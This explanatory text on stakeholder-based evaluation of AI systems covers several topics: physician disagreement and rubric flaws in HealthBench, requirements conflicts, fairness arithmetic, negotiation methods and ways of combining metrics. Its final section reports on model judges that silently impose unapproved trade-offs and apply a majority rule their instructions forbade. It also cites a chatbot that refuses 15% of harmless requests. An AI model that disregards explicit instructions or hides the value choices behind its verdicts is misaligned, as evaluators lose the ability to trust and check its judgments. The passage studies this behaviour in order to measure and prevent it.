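OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's decisions against 60,896 grades from physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Macro-F1 is a fairer measure than simple agreement because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A judge that passed everything would agree with 77% of their grades, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

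A score of 0.709 is far from perfect, but physicians also disagreed with each other. Two physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time, and the model agreed with physicians at rates in the same range. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

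This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can stand in for one more physician on the criteria that OpenAI tested. However, OpenAI tested only 34 criteria, all shared by many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were specific to one conversation, so OpenAI's check did not cover them.

#### Why physicians disagree

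Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagreed when grading responses. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one response graded against one criterion. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses.

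Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. This effect explained only about 3% of the variation, but evaluators can address it. The rail operator could give graders the full application and the recruiter's question along with the chatbot's answer.

#### Whose concerns physicians can represent

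Physicians can judge well whether a response misses an emergency or recommends a dangerous dose, and they know a good deal about what patients misunderstand. But a patient may also worry about the cost of a test or about who can read what they typed. Physicians may not think to write criteria about these worries, and if they do, they are standing in for patients. A high HealthBench score therefore means that a response meets the standards physicians set on patients' behalf, which may differ from patients' own.

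*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, raises a different objection, that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for its choice of criteria or their weights. *GAPS* derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes their medical basis easier to check but brings them no closer to patients' concerns.

Researchers were still using the original HealthBench in October 2026, alongside several extensions. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, covers clinicians' own tasks. Physicians are the users in these tasks, so their criteria can express their own concerns. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) is a subset of the original that clinicians reviewed for mental health. MentalHealthBench has new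 conversations in 11 languages and expert-written criteria.

#### Flaws in the rubrics themselves

Clinical expertise does not guarantee a well-built rubric. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined criteria that combine several requirements. Suppose a rubric for the rail operator's chatbot awards six points if an answer mentions at least one of three things: the applicant's role in a disruption, how long it lasted and how it ended. An answer that says only how long the disruption lasted earns all six points. If the evaluator splits the criterion into three worth two points each, the same answer earns two.

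Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria in HealthBench Professional and regraded the same responses. In conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, scores fell by 8 to 16 points in their first set of tests. Where a criterion had required "all of" several things, splitting it allowed partial credit, and scores rose by about 19 points. Across the whole benchmark, the net change was at most about three points, and the ranking of the six models stayed the same.

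The stable ranking is reassuring for a buyer choosing between models. But the rail operator is comparing one tool with a pass mark, so a shift of three points could change the result. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that neither way of scoring is automatically right, because the criterion's author may have meant "at least one of" literally. The controller who proposed the criterion would have to say whether that was the intended meaning.

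The researchers also asked five models to find flawed criteria. The models barely agreed on which ones were flawed, although models agreed closely on whether a response met a criterion. This inconsistency in judging rubrics is a reason to keep people involved in writing them.

### How far automated scoring can follow

HealthBench supports Nguyen and colleagues' plan to automate scoring after stakeholders have worked on the definition, but only for written answers and a limited set of yes-or-no criteria. In the image study, however, a model judge failed on some of the features that participants cared about most. In the classroom, gaps in the scheme became clear only when students read their own labelled words. Stakeholders therefore need to come back at least once to look at scored cases. Nguyen and colleagues suggest asking them to find false positives and false negatives.

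Judges can also err in either direction. GPT-4o was usually too lenient with images, but in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical conversations, GPT-5.1 was stricter than both groups of experts. Labels from stakeholders can improve a judge as well as test it. In the same study, training a small model on physicians' decisions raised its macro-F1 from 0.782 to 0.844 against one group of experts and from 0.771 to 0.808 against the other.

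The rail operator could use a judge to find chatbot answers that speculate about an applicant's health. People would first label a sample of answers, using the final wording of the criterion, since graders' standards can drift while they work. The sample needs enough bad answers to show what share of them the judge catches (*c*) and what share of good answers it wrongly flags (*w*). If the judge then flags a share *q* of all answers, the true share of bad ones is approximately:

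(*q* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of bad answers, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 12% of 10,000 new answers. The estimated share of bad answers is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the sample used to measure those rates, so the operator would have to measure them again whenever the chatbot or the judge changed.

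The correction makes the total more accurate but doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong. Of the 1,200 answers the judge flagged, about 450 would be wrongly flagged, and it would have missed nearly 190 bad ones. The corrected total may be good enough for comparing the chatbot with a pass mark. But a person should check any answer that leads to a decision about an individual, because the judge isn't reliable enough to establish whether the chatbot speculated about a particular applicant.

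If a judge does badly on one criterion, the operator can reword it, add examples or have people grade it. Dropping the criterion would be the worst choice if it matters to stakeholders. Separate yes-or-no criteria also leave a judge little room to trade one off against another.

Johnson and colleagues simplified their rubrics by leaving out criteria that participants disagreed on, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape. They warn that this can reproduce the dominant view. Recruiters at the rail operator might want the chatbot to mention career gaps, while disabled applicants might want it not to. A rubric that left out career gaps would be easier to automate, but the chatbot would still either mention them or not.

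## Finding and negotiating conflicts between requirements

Recruiters who want the chatbot to mention career gaps are in conflict with disabled applicants who don't. Before anyone negotiates, the evaluator should find the cause of such a conflict. People may be using different words for the same thing, which a glossary can fix. Requirements may conflict only in some situations, as they do here because many applications have no gap, and a design change can often avoid the conflict. If the requirements can never both be met, someone has to give one up.

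### Disputes over words

*Requirements Interaction Management*, a 2003 survey by Robinson, Pawlowski and Volkov of research on conflicting requirements, describes three mismatches of language: two names for one thing, one name for two things, and one thing recorded in different formats. The rail operator could easily have all three.

Suppose recruiters want "overrides" to take one click, while managers want a written reason for every "exception". These requirements conflict because both words mean shortlisting an applicant against the tool's ranking, but the different wording hides the conflict. Or suppose the operator promises to delete applications 30 days after "rejection". Its recruiters count from the day they send the letter, but the vendor's software counts from the day the applicant falls below the cut. If letters take six weeks, the software deletes an application before the applicant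 hears the result, so nobody can investigate a complaint. Differences in data format can also cause problems. If one region records employment by date and another only total years of service, career gaps are visible only in the first.

Tidying the language can also expose a real conflict, as it does with overrides. Robinson and colleagues point out that inconsistent requirements often reflect inconsistent needs, which developers ought to see. An evaluator who quietly merges two statements into one may be hiding a disagreement.

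### Requirements that clash only sometimes

*Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) examines *divergence*, a common and weaker form of conflict in which goals are compatible until a particular situation, called a boundary condition, arises. *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues) illustrates divergence with a mine pump that must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane. These goals can both be met until high water and methane occur together.

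Let G₁ to Gₙ be the goals, Dom the relevant facts about the world, and B a possible boundary condition. Degiovanni and colleagues give three tests for B:

1. {Dom, B, G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ} ⊨ false
2. {Dom, B, all the goals except Gᵢ} ⊭ false, for each i from 1 to n
3. B ≠ ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ)

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so a set of statements that entails "false" contradicts itself. The tests require that the goals cannot all hold when B does, that dropping any one goal removes the contradiction, and that B is more than the statement "the goals are not all met". B must also be consistent with the facts in Dom, or the second test would fail.

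The hiring tool has a divergence of this kind. Suppose the operator must delete each application within 30 days of receiving it, and must also audit the year's applications for differences between groups. In the notation used earlier for ambulances:

- G₁: Received(r) ⇒ ◊≤30 days Deleted(r)
- G₂: AuditDue(y) ∧ ReceivedIn(r, y) ⇒ Readable(r)
- Dom: Deleted(r) ⇒ nobody can ever read r again
- B: ◊ ∃ r, y: AuditDue(y) ∧ ReceivedIn(r, y) ∧ Age(r) > 30 days

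Condition B holds if, on some audit day, an application from that year is more than 30 days old. An operator that recruits all year in 20 regions will meet this condition every time, while one that recruited only in the month before its audit never would. If 12,000 applications arrive evenly over the year, only about 1,000 will still exist on audit day, and the audit will cover only the last month's applicants.

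Analysts can find a boundary condition by assuming that one goal has failed and working backwards through the others, a technique called regression. Here, the audit fails if an application is unreadable, which happens if the operator has deleted it. G₁ requires deletion by day 30, so the audit fails for any application older than that. Analysts can also use rules of thumb, such as checking for conflicts wherever one goal requires giving people information and another requires keeping the same information confidential.

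Degiovanni and colleagues automated the search for boundary conditions. Their software builds a graph of all the ways to satisfy a set of goals, and anything outside the graph is a candidate boundary condition. For the pump, it returned a broader condition than "high water and methane", which also covers moments when only one danger is present and the pump is in the wrong state. The broader condition misses fewer cases, but a miner would find the shorter one easier to discuss. The software also needs every goal to be written in temporal logic, and it cannot find a clash with a goal that nobody has written down.

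Boundary conditions can be deadly. Robinson and colleagues describe the software of the Airbus A320, which prevented braking in the air by waiting until the wheels registered the aircraft's full weight. When a Lufthansa crew landed in Warsaw on a waterlogged runway in high winds, the wheels did not register it, so the brakes, spoilers and reverse thrust stayed off for up to nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the runway, and people were injured and killed. They suggest putting more effort into boundary conditions that are likely to occur. For safety-critical requirements, unlikely conditions can deserve just as much effort.

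### Ways out of a divergence

Van Lamsweerde and colleagues resolve divergences by adding goals or rewriting existing ones. Their main techniques, as Robinson and colleagues list them, give the rail operator several choices:

| Technique | Applied to deletion and audit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the situation | Audit every month, before any application is 30 days old, and add up the counts at the end of the year | If hiring takes ten weeks, a monthly audit covers rankings but not who got the job |
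| Weaken a goal | By day 30, delete names and free text but keep each applicant's group, rank and outcome until the audit | An unusual applicant in a small region may still be identifiable |
| Restore the lost goal | Keep everything until the audit, then delete it within a week | The operator breaks its deletion rule for up to a year |
| Anticipate the conflict | On day 25, copy the figures the audit needs into a running total | Nobody can correct a mistake in the total after day 30 |
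| Choose another way to meet the underlying goal | Send the applications to an independent auditor and delete the operator's own copies | The applications still exist, and the auditor could lose them |

Weakening G₁ means adding an alternative to it:

Received(r) ⇒ ◊≤30 days [Deleted(r) ∨ Reduced(r)]

The audit goal then has to change as well, so that it asks only for the fields that remain in a reduced record.

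The best choice depends on why people wanted the rule. If applicants fear that a manager will look up an old application when they apply again, keeping only monthly counts protects them fully. But the counts cover only what somebody thought to measure at the time. If someone complains in November that the tool penalises career gaps, the operator will have no January applications to check. It could still run paired test applications through the same version of the tool, but these would not show how many real applicants lost out.

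The evaluator should also ask where the 30 days came from. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary but sets no 30-day limit. If the operator made the promise itself, it can change the limit for future applicants, but people who have already applied relied on the old one.

Another technique is to split a category, which might settle the dispute over career gaps. The chatbot could report that a safety certificate has lapsed, which recruiters need to know, and omit other gaps and the reasons for them. Disabled applicants would have to say whether this is enough, since a lapsed certificate can itself hint at an illness.

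Any of these changes can cause a new conflict. For instance, sending applications to an outside auditor might breach a promise not to share them. The evaluator therefore has to check the revised requirements against all the others.

### Requirements that can never hold together

The best-known example of an inescapable conflict is COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants had been rated higher risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. By ProPublica's own figures, 63% of the Black defendants with that rating reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants.

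Both sides had their numbers right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in a 2017 paper why a score like this generally cannot satisfy both. Her result uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of people who reoffend.
- Precision, *PPV*, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The false-negative rate, *FNR*, is the share of reoffenders whom the score does not flag.
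- The false-positive rate, *FPR*, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − *FNR*)*pN* of them. If precision is *PPV*, each correct flag comes with (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* wrong ones on average. The number of wrong flags is therefore (1 − *FNR*)*pN* × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV*. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives:

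*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false-negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The false-positive rates must then differ whenever the base rates do, unless the score makes no false positives at all. With a precision of 0.7 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, two groups of 1,000 people look like this:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
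|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 13% |

A designer can equalise the error rates instead, but then precision differs. If both groups have a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 30%, a flag is right 78% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. A judge would have to treat the same flag as stronger evidence against defendants in the first group than against those in the second.

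Any two of the three equalities are compatible in this example, so a team that compared requirements in pairs would find no conflict. The conflict appears only when all three are required, base rates are unequal and predictions are imperfect. More accurate predictions would narrow the gap in false-positive rates without closing it. With a precision of 0.9 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, the false-positive rates would be 10% and about 4%. The system could then meet a requirement that the rates differ by no more than ten percentage points, but not a requirement that they be equal.

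The base rate is open to challenge. Data on reoffending usually record arrests or charges, so heavier policing of one group can raise its measured base rate. The formula still holds for the measured rates, but the measured difference between groups may overstate the real one.

#### The same arithmetic in hiring

For the hiring tool, flagging an applicant means putting them on the shortlist, and the base rate is the share of applicants who could do the job well. Suitable applicants care most about the false-negative rate, because it is their chance of being wrongly rejected. Hiring managers care about precision. A false positive is an unsuitable applicant who gets an interview, which takes up the operator's time but does the applicant little harm. So the operator could require equal precision and equal false-negative rates across groups, and let the false-positive rates differ.

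This choice can conflict with another fairness test, which commonly requires the lower group's rate of favourable decisions to be at least 0.8 times the higher group's. In the table above, the tool would shortlist 500 people from one group and 300 from the other, so the ratio is 0.6 and the tool fails. When precision and false-negative rates are equal across the groups, the ratio of shortlisting rates equals the ratio of base rates, so adjusting the tool while keeping them equal cannot change the ratio.

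The operator should then check how it defined "suitable". If the definition requires ten years of unbroken service, it lowers the base rate for people who took time off for treatment. Removing a criterion that the job doesn't need might bring the base rates closer together. If they still differ, the operator has to choose which equality to give up, and the people affected should have a say.

### Negotiating with WinWin

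Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the University of Southern California, developed a negotiation method called WinWin for choices like this. *From Requirements Negotiation to Software Architectural Decisions* quotes its principle, "Make everyone a winner". Boehm and his colleagues had noticed that common ways of settling a software project leave somebody out. For example, a quick, cheap and sloppy product suits the developer and the customer who pays for it, but not the people who use it.

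The method keeps a record of four things: *win conditions* (what each stakeholder wants), *issues* (conflicts and risks), *options* for resolving them, and *agreements*. Kukreja (2018) lists eight steps, which a facilitator can speed up. At the rail operator they might go as follows:

1. **Refine and expand the topics.** The group adds "what happens to rejected applications" to an agenda that covered only speed and accuracy.
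2. **Collect win conditions where everyone can see them.** Recruiters want to finish each shortlist in one morning. Applicants want a person to read every application before the operator rejects it.
3. **Clarify them and remove duplicates.** It turns out that by "read", applicants mean the whole application and not the chatbot's summary.
4. **Write a glossary.** The group agrees on the day when a rejection takes effect.
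5. **Prioritise win conditions** by business value and ease of realisation.
6. **Discuss the issues and constraints that emerge.** With 400 applications and four hours, a recruiter has 36 seconds for each.
7. **Record the issues and options.** Three minutes for each application would take 20 hours. If a person reads an application only when a rejected applicant asks, and 40 ask, five minutes each comes to 200 minutes.
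8. **Negotiate agreements.** The group settles on reading by request, with a second morning for it, provided that the rejection letter tells applicants they can ask.

Everyone gives something up in this invented agreement. Recruiters spend a second morning on each shortlist, and a person reads an application only after it has been rejected. Step 5 needs care because a rejected applicant's wish may have little "business value" to the operator. The group could also score how much damage ignoring each win condition would do, as on the Robertsons' requirement cards.

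#### What happened when teams used it

Most of the evidence comes from student projects. Robinson and colleagues summarise two years of results from 37 teams. Between 40% and 60% of requirements were involved in conflicts, but the teams settled 45% to 69% of the conflicts after considering only one option. System qualities such as reliability caused the most conflict, about twice as much as the way the system would operate.

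Boehm and Egyed (1998) studied teams designing multimedia archives for libraries and found that most win conditions were uncontroversial. This finding fits the lower end of the survey's range but not the upper end. By both accounts, conflict was common and much of it was easy to settle.

The rail operator will probably find negotiation harder than the students did. *Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns* reports that teams with more realistic projects took longer to resolve conflicts and find options than teams with hypothetical ones. None of these results compares WinWin with another way of negotiating, so they show that people can use the method but not whether it produces better agreements.

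The same research found that users and customers contributed most when teams were identifying goals, while developers contributed most to spotting conflicts and proposing options. This is a good reason to include the vendor's engineers in the negotiation, though without a vote. For example, the engineers know that the software deletes applications automatically, but recruiters may not.

Record-keeping can become a burden. In one wiki-based version of WinWin, each team had to maintain 30 to 50 pages, according to *Process Implications of Social Networking-Based Requirements Negotiation Tools*. A shared table with one row per issue would probably be enough for the rail operator.

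Robinson and colleagues use research on negotiation and decision-making to suggest an order for the work. Each side should work out its own priorities before meeting the others, and the group should start with the simplest conflicts, because settling them builds trust. Starting with the most important requirements risks leaving no time or money for the rest.

### What is not up for negotiation

Some requirements should never be traded away. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso et al., 2026) separates "hard ethics", fixed constraints such as safety and certification, from "soft ethics", values such as autonomy, privacy and fairness that leave room for compromise.

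The distinction is useful, but sorting requirements by the name of the value is risky. Privacy and fairness are partly matters of law, and the rail operator cannot bargain away its duties to disabled applicants or its duties under data protection law. It would do better to sort requirements by their source. A requirement is fixed if it comes from a law, a safety regulator or the hazard analysis, and whoever calls it fixed has to name that source. Otherwise, people could protect any preference by calling it non-negotiable. The evaluator should also check the fixed requirements against each other before the first meeting. If three of them were equal precision, equal false-negative rates and equal false-positive rates, no realistic tool could meet them all.

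Silva Junior and colleagues also built software that looks for conflicts between values. It translates goals into rules close to ordinary English, in the form "when this happens, then do that, unless…", and checks them for consistency. A conflict is *vacuous* if triggering one rule always breaks another, and *situational* if the rules clash in at least one possible situation, much as with a boundary condition.

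The researchers tried it on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The software found a situational conflict in which a patient might switch to partial tracking while the system was still monitoring them outdoors. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then met to resolve it. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the sensors transmit it, and they removed the rule restricting outdoor tracking.

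The check worked, since it gave the three participants a specific problem to solve, but none of them was a patient. A patient who had asked for less tracking would still wear sensors that collected the data, and only patients can say whether anonymising it respects their request. One session with three specialists is also too little to show how well the method works in general.

### Letting models argue it out

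Some researchers have also automated the negotiation. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assigns five language-model agents one concern each: safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and privacy, or ethics and compliance. Each agent proposes requirements for a system. Pairs of agents then criticise and refine each other's proposals for up to three rounds.

A separate program selects which proposals to keep, using a theory of argument that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It treats every proposal, criticism and refinement as an argument that may attack others. In its most cautious version, the program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments it has already accepted, and repeats this step until it can accept no more.

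In one test, the agents designed the sensors of a self-driving car. The safety agent proposed allowing 500 milliseconds for a thorough check of sensor data. The efficiency agent objected that the car has to plan its next move within 30 milliseconds. They settled on a fast check within 30 milliseconds, a slower one running in the background, and a fallback.

The program accepted both this design and the original 500-millisecond proposal. The efficiency agent's later agreement had defeated its own objection, and the final design had defeated the intermediate version, so no objection to the first proposal remained. Cheng and colleagues treat the revived proposal as a record of the original intent and merge it with the final design in a later step. Still, a reader who took "accepted" literally would find two incompatible time limits on the list, which is not what the negotiators meant, even though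 the program applied its rule consistently.

The results are mixed:

- Three raters scored how well the system justified its decisions at 4.32 out of 5, against 3.07 for a version without the formal arguments. But they saw the argument graph for one version and only a bare list of requirements for the other, so the main finding is that some explanation beats none. The raters also agreed only weakly with each other (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).
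- On average, 41% of accepted requirements had a complete trail back to the original proposal.
- The accepted requirements covered 84.7% of the relevant clauses in technical standards, against 98.2% without the formal arguments. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stricter acceptance, which drops some proposals that later ones replaced.

The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Current models would probably argue better, but they would still argue for abstract qualities. None of the five agents represents a recruiter who fears blame or an applicant who wants a person to read the form. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the simulated disputes reflect those of real stakeholders. If the rail operator relied on such simulations, it might resolve imaginary conflicts and miss real ones.

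Automation could still help with a real negotiation. A model could suggest possible conflicts for people to confirm or dismiss, and the argument program could record why the group accepted each requirement. Cheng and colleagues' program can recalculate the result in under a second when somebody removes an objection. The operator's negotiators could use it to see which agreements depend on the recruiters' claim that they have only one morning for each shortlist. If managers then offered a second morning, the group would know which agreements to reopen.

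## Combining metrics when stakeholders still disagree

Stakeholder groups can finish negotiating with an understanding of each other's views and still want different things. But the rail operator has to buy one version of the hiring tool or none. To choose, it has to combine several metrics into one decision, and how it combines them can affect the choice more than the scores do.

### One set of scores, two winners

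Suppose the vendor offers two versions. In these invented figures, time saved is the share of shortlisting time the tool saves, and errors caught is the share of wrong rankings that recruiters correct. Equal treatment is the shortlisting rate for disabled applicants divided by the rate for other applicants.

| Metric | Version A | Version B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
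| Errors caught | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Equal treatment | 0.78 | 0.83 | −0.05 |

Managers give these metrics weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Applicants give them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives:

- Managers: (0.6 × 0.20) − (0.2 × 0.10) − (0.2 × 0.05) = +0.09
- Applicants: (0.2 × 0.20) − (0.3 × 0.10) − (0.5 × 0.05) = −0.015

Managers' weights favour A and applicants' weights favour B, although both groups accept the same scores.

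Averaging the two sets of weights gives +0.0375, which favours A, but taking a simple average is itself a decision to give the two groups equal influence. If managers' weights count for a share *t* of the total and applicants' weights for the rest, the result is 0.105*t* − 0.015, so A wins whenever *t* is more than one-seventh. If the groups have agreed only that some mixture of their weights would be reasonable, that agreement doesn't determine a winner.

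Other defaults that look neutral give opposite results. Weighting the three metrics equally favours A by about 0.017, while counting how many metrics each version wins favours B by two to one.

Weights also depend on the scale of each metric. Suppose the vendor reports time saved as a share of the best version's saving, so that A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.67. Applicants' weights now favour A by 0.012, though no applicant has changed their mind. An evaluator should therefore ask people about concrete trades instead of weights. If the operator shortlists 10% of non-disabled applicants, A would shortlist 78 of every 1,000 disabled applicants and B would shortlist 83. Applicants' original weights imply that saving another eighth of recruiters' time would make up for shortlisting five fewer disabled applicants per 1,000. Applicants who find that trade unacceptable either gave the wrong weights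 or do not want a weighted sum.

### What each rule assumes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three ways of comparing people's welfare. A *unit comparison* sets one person's gain against another's loss. A *level comparison* says which person is worse off. A *zero comparison* says only whether someone is above or below a fixed point, such as the limit of what they can accept. The common ways of combining metrics rely on different comparisons:

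| Rule | What it assumes about comparing harms | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Report the scores separately | Nothing | No winner, since each version is better at something |
| Set a minimum for each metric | Each group can say what is unacceptable | Depends on the minimum |
| Add up weighted scores | A gain for one group can offset a loss for another at a known rate | A or B, depending on the weights |
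| Hold a vote | Nothing about the size of a harm, but each group needs a number of votes | A tie, if managers and applicants have one vote each |
| Choose the version that is best for the worst-off group | Somebody can say which group is worst off | Depends on which group that is |

Reporting each metric's score separately hides the least information and lets the operator discard any version that is worse than another on at least one metric and better on none. But if two versions remain, an executive who sees only the separate scores will still weigh the metrics against each other, probably without recording how.

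The worst-off rule is easiest to defend when every group faces the same harm. Suppose version C wrongly rejects 12% of strong applicants without a disability and 20% of strong disabled applicants, while version D rejects 14% and 18%. If a tenth of strong applicants are disabled, C wrongly rejects fewer overall (12.8% versus 14.4%), but the rule chooses D because D is better for the worst-off group. The rule is much harder to apply when the harms differ, because someone must decide, for example, whether a wrongly rejected applicant is worse off than a recruiter whose manager blames her for a bad hire. The rule can also impose a large loss on most people for a tiny gain to a few, since it would still choose D if D rejected 19.9% of strong disabled applicants.

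### When a minimum decides

Now suppose the operator requires a score of at least 0.80 on equal treatment. A fails with 0.78 and B passes with 0.83, so B wins whatever the weights. With a minimum of 0.75, both versions pass and stakeholders are back to disputing the weights. With a minimum of 0.85, both fail and the operator buys neither. The minimum rules out A but not B only if it is above 0.78 and no higher than 0.83, so the operator needs to set it before anyone sees the scores.

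When a metric has a required minimum, good results on other metrics can't make up for missing it. Version A would still fail even if it saved 95% of recruiters' time. A minimum is appropriate for a legal duty or a safety requirement, but using one for an ordinary preference may mean losing a large benefit because of a trivial shortfall.

It can also be impossible for any single version of a system to meet every stakeholder's minimum standard. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests. The permissive version's rates are 0.9% and 3%. A safety team will accept at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer will accept at most 10% refusals. Neither version meets both limits, but the developer can send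 a random 55% of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one. The average rates are then 0.46% and 9.6%, which are within both limits.

A regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%. To meet that cap, the developer must send at least 75% of conversations to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows at most 58%. No mixture meets both limits, so the developer has to choose which one to break.

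Counting unhappy stakeholders is a crude way to decide because it ignores how far each result is from what they wanted. Only the customer objects whether the developer sends 75% or all of the conversations to the cautious version, but refusals exceed the limit by two percentage points in the first case and five in the second. Adding up such shortfalls across stakeholders doesn't work either, because a tenth of a point in harmful replies and a tenth of a point in refusals may not be equally serious.

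Teh and Goldberg instead measure how far a mixture is from one that each stakeholder would accept. With two versions, this distance is proportional to the share of conversations that the developer would have to reroute. They combine the distances using a formula with an adjustable setting, *p*. At *p* = 1 it gives the average distance, and as *p* rises it gives more weight to the largest. In the chatbot example, every mixture between 58% and 75% has the same average distance. Minimising the largest distance selects the midpoint, 67%, which is equally far from what the regulator and the customer would accept. Harmful replies are then 0.37% and refusals 11%.

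That compromise breaks the regulator's cap, so it would be unusable if the cap were law. The method also avoids the problem of units only by assuming that rerouting 1% of conversations matters equally to everyone. Teh and Goldberg tested it on synthetic data, with no real stakeholders. Random mixing would also suit the hiring tool badly. The average might satisfy a fairness limit, but each applicant would be assessed by only one version, and some would lose a job because of which one they got.

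### Withholding a verdict

When people can agree on a range of weights but not on exact ones, an evaluator can check whether the whole range gives the same answer. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, set out this test for comparing two outputs or systems. Let *x* be the list of differences between A and B, and let *W* be the set of weightings that the stakeholders allow. The evaluator calculates the lowest and highest weighted difference:

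[ min *w*·*x* , max *w*·*x* ], for all *w* in *W*

If the lowest value is above zero, A wins under every allowed weighting. If the highest is below zero, B does. Otherwise, the evaluator does not pick a winner. For the hiring tool, the interval runs from −0.015 to +0.09, so the winner depends on which allowed weighting is used. The evaluator only needs to test the two groups' own weights, because these always produce the extremes.

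The operator can still reach a decision by adding a premise and stating it openly. If it rules that managers' weights must count for at least a quarter, the interval becomes +0.011 to +0.09 and A wins. The operator should then record that A won because of this ruling, and who made it. Applicants could challenge the ruling, but they would struggle to challenge a total presented without it. The test covers only weighted sums, so the operator would have to apply any minimum or veto as a separate rule, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

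Stating assumptions about how much each criterion matters settles more comparisons but leads to more mistakes. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI responses on four criteria, including safety, and also named an overall winner. They first applied a strict rule that a winner had to be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons, and where the person had named a winner, the rule contradicted them 0.9% of the time. The researchers then required each criterion to have a weight between 20% and 40%, which in practice let three criteria outvote one. This decided another 2.5% of comparisons, but 3.9% of the new verdicts contradicted the person's choice. A second version let safety have a weight of up to 55%, and it gave no verdict in all 238 cases where safety favored one response and the other three criteria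 favored the other.

The undecided cases are a good place to focus human effort. When the researchers used equal weights to force a decision on most comparisons, 8% of the verdicts were on comparisons that the 20–40% weights could not settle, and those verdicts contained 54% of the errors.

### Model judges that choose a trade-off by themselves

Many evaluators give a model judge a list of criteria and ask which of two answers is better, without saying how to weigh the criteria against each other. If the judge picks a winner anyway, it has supplied a trade-off that nobody approved. Pan and colleagues call this *silent value completion* when the judge does not state the assumption it relied on. They built TradeoffBench to measure how often this happens.

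The test uses simple tasks, such as comparing 66 with 11, and five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. In the most controlled version, the judge sees only a list of which answer wins on each criterion, not the answers themselves. The instructions allow it to name a winner only under the strict rule. They forbid it to invent weights or decide by a majority of criteria, and they provide a separate label for conflicts that the rule cannot decide.

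Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled all 2,855 cases that had no conflict. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer in both orders, and that answer always won on more criteria. The models had applied the majority rule that the instructions banned. For the rail operator, such a judge would tend to favour version B, regardless of what anyone thought of the size of the differences.

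Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the judge had exact scores. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. They also got all the easy cases right, so they were not avoiding errors by refusing to decide.

GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, judged 400 presentations of conflicting answers. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the instructions left the trade-off open, it named one in 176 cases (44%), even though its own scores showed a conflict in every one. In 119 of those cases, it gave no reason for preferring one criterion to another. The two sets of instructions also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, leaving the rule out is an avoidable risk, since stating it takes only one paragraph in the judge's instructions.

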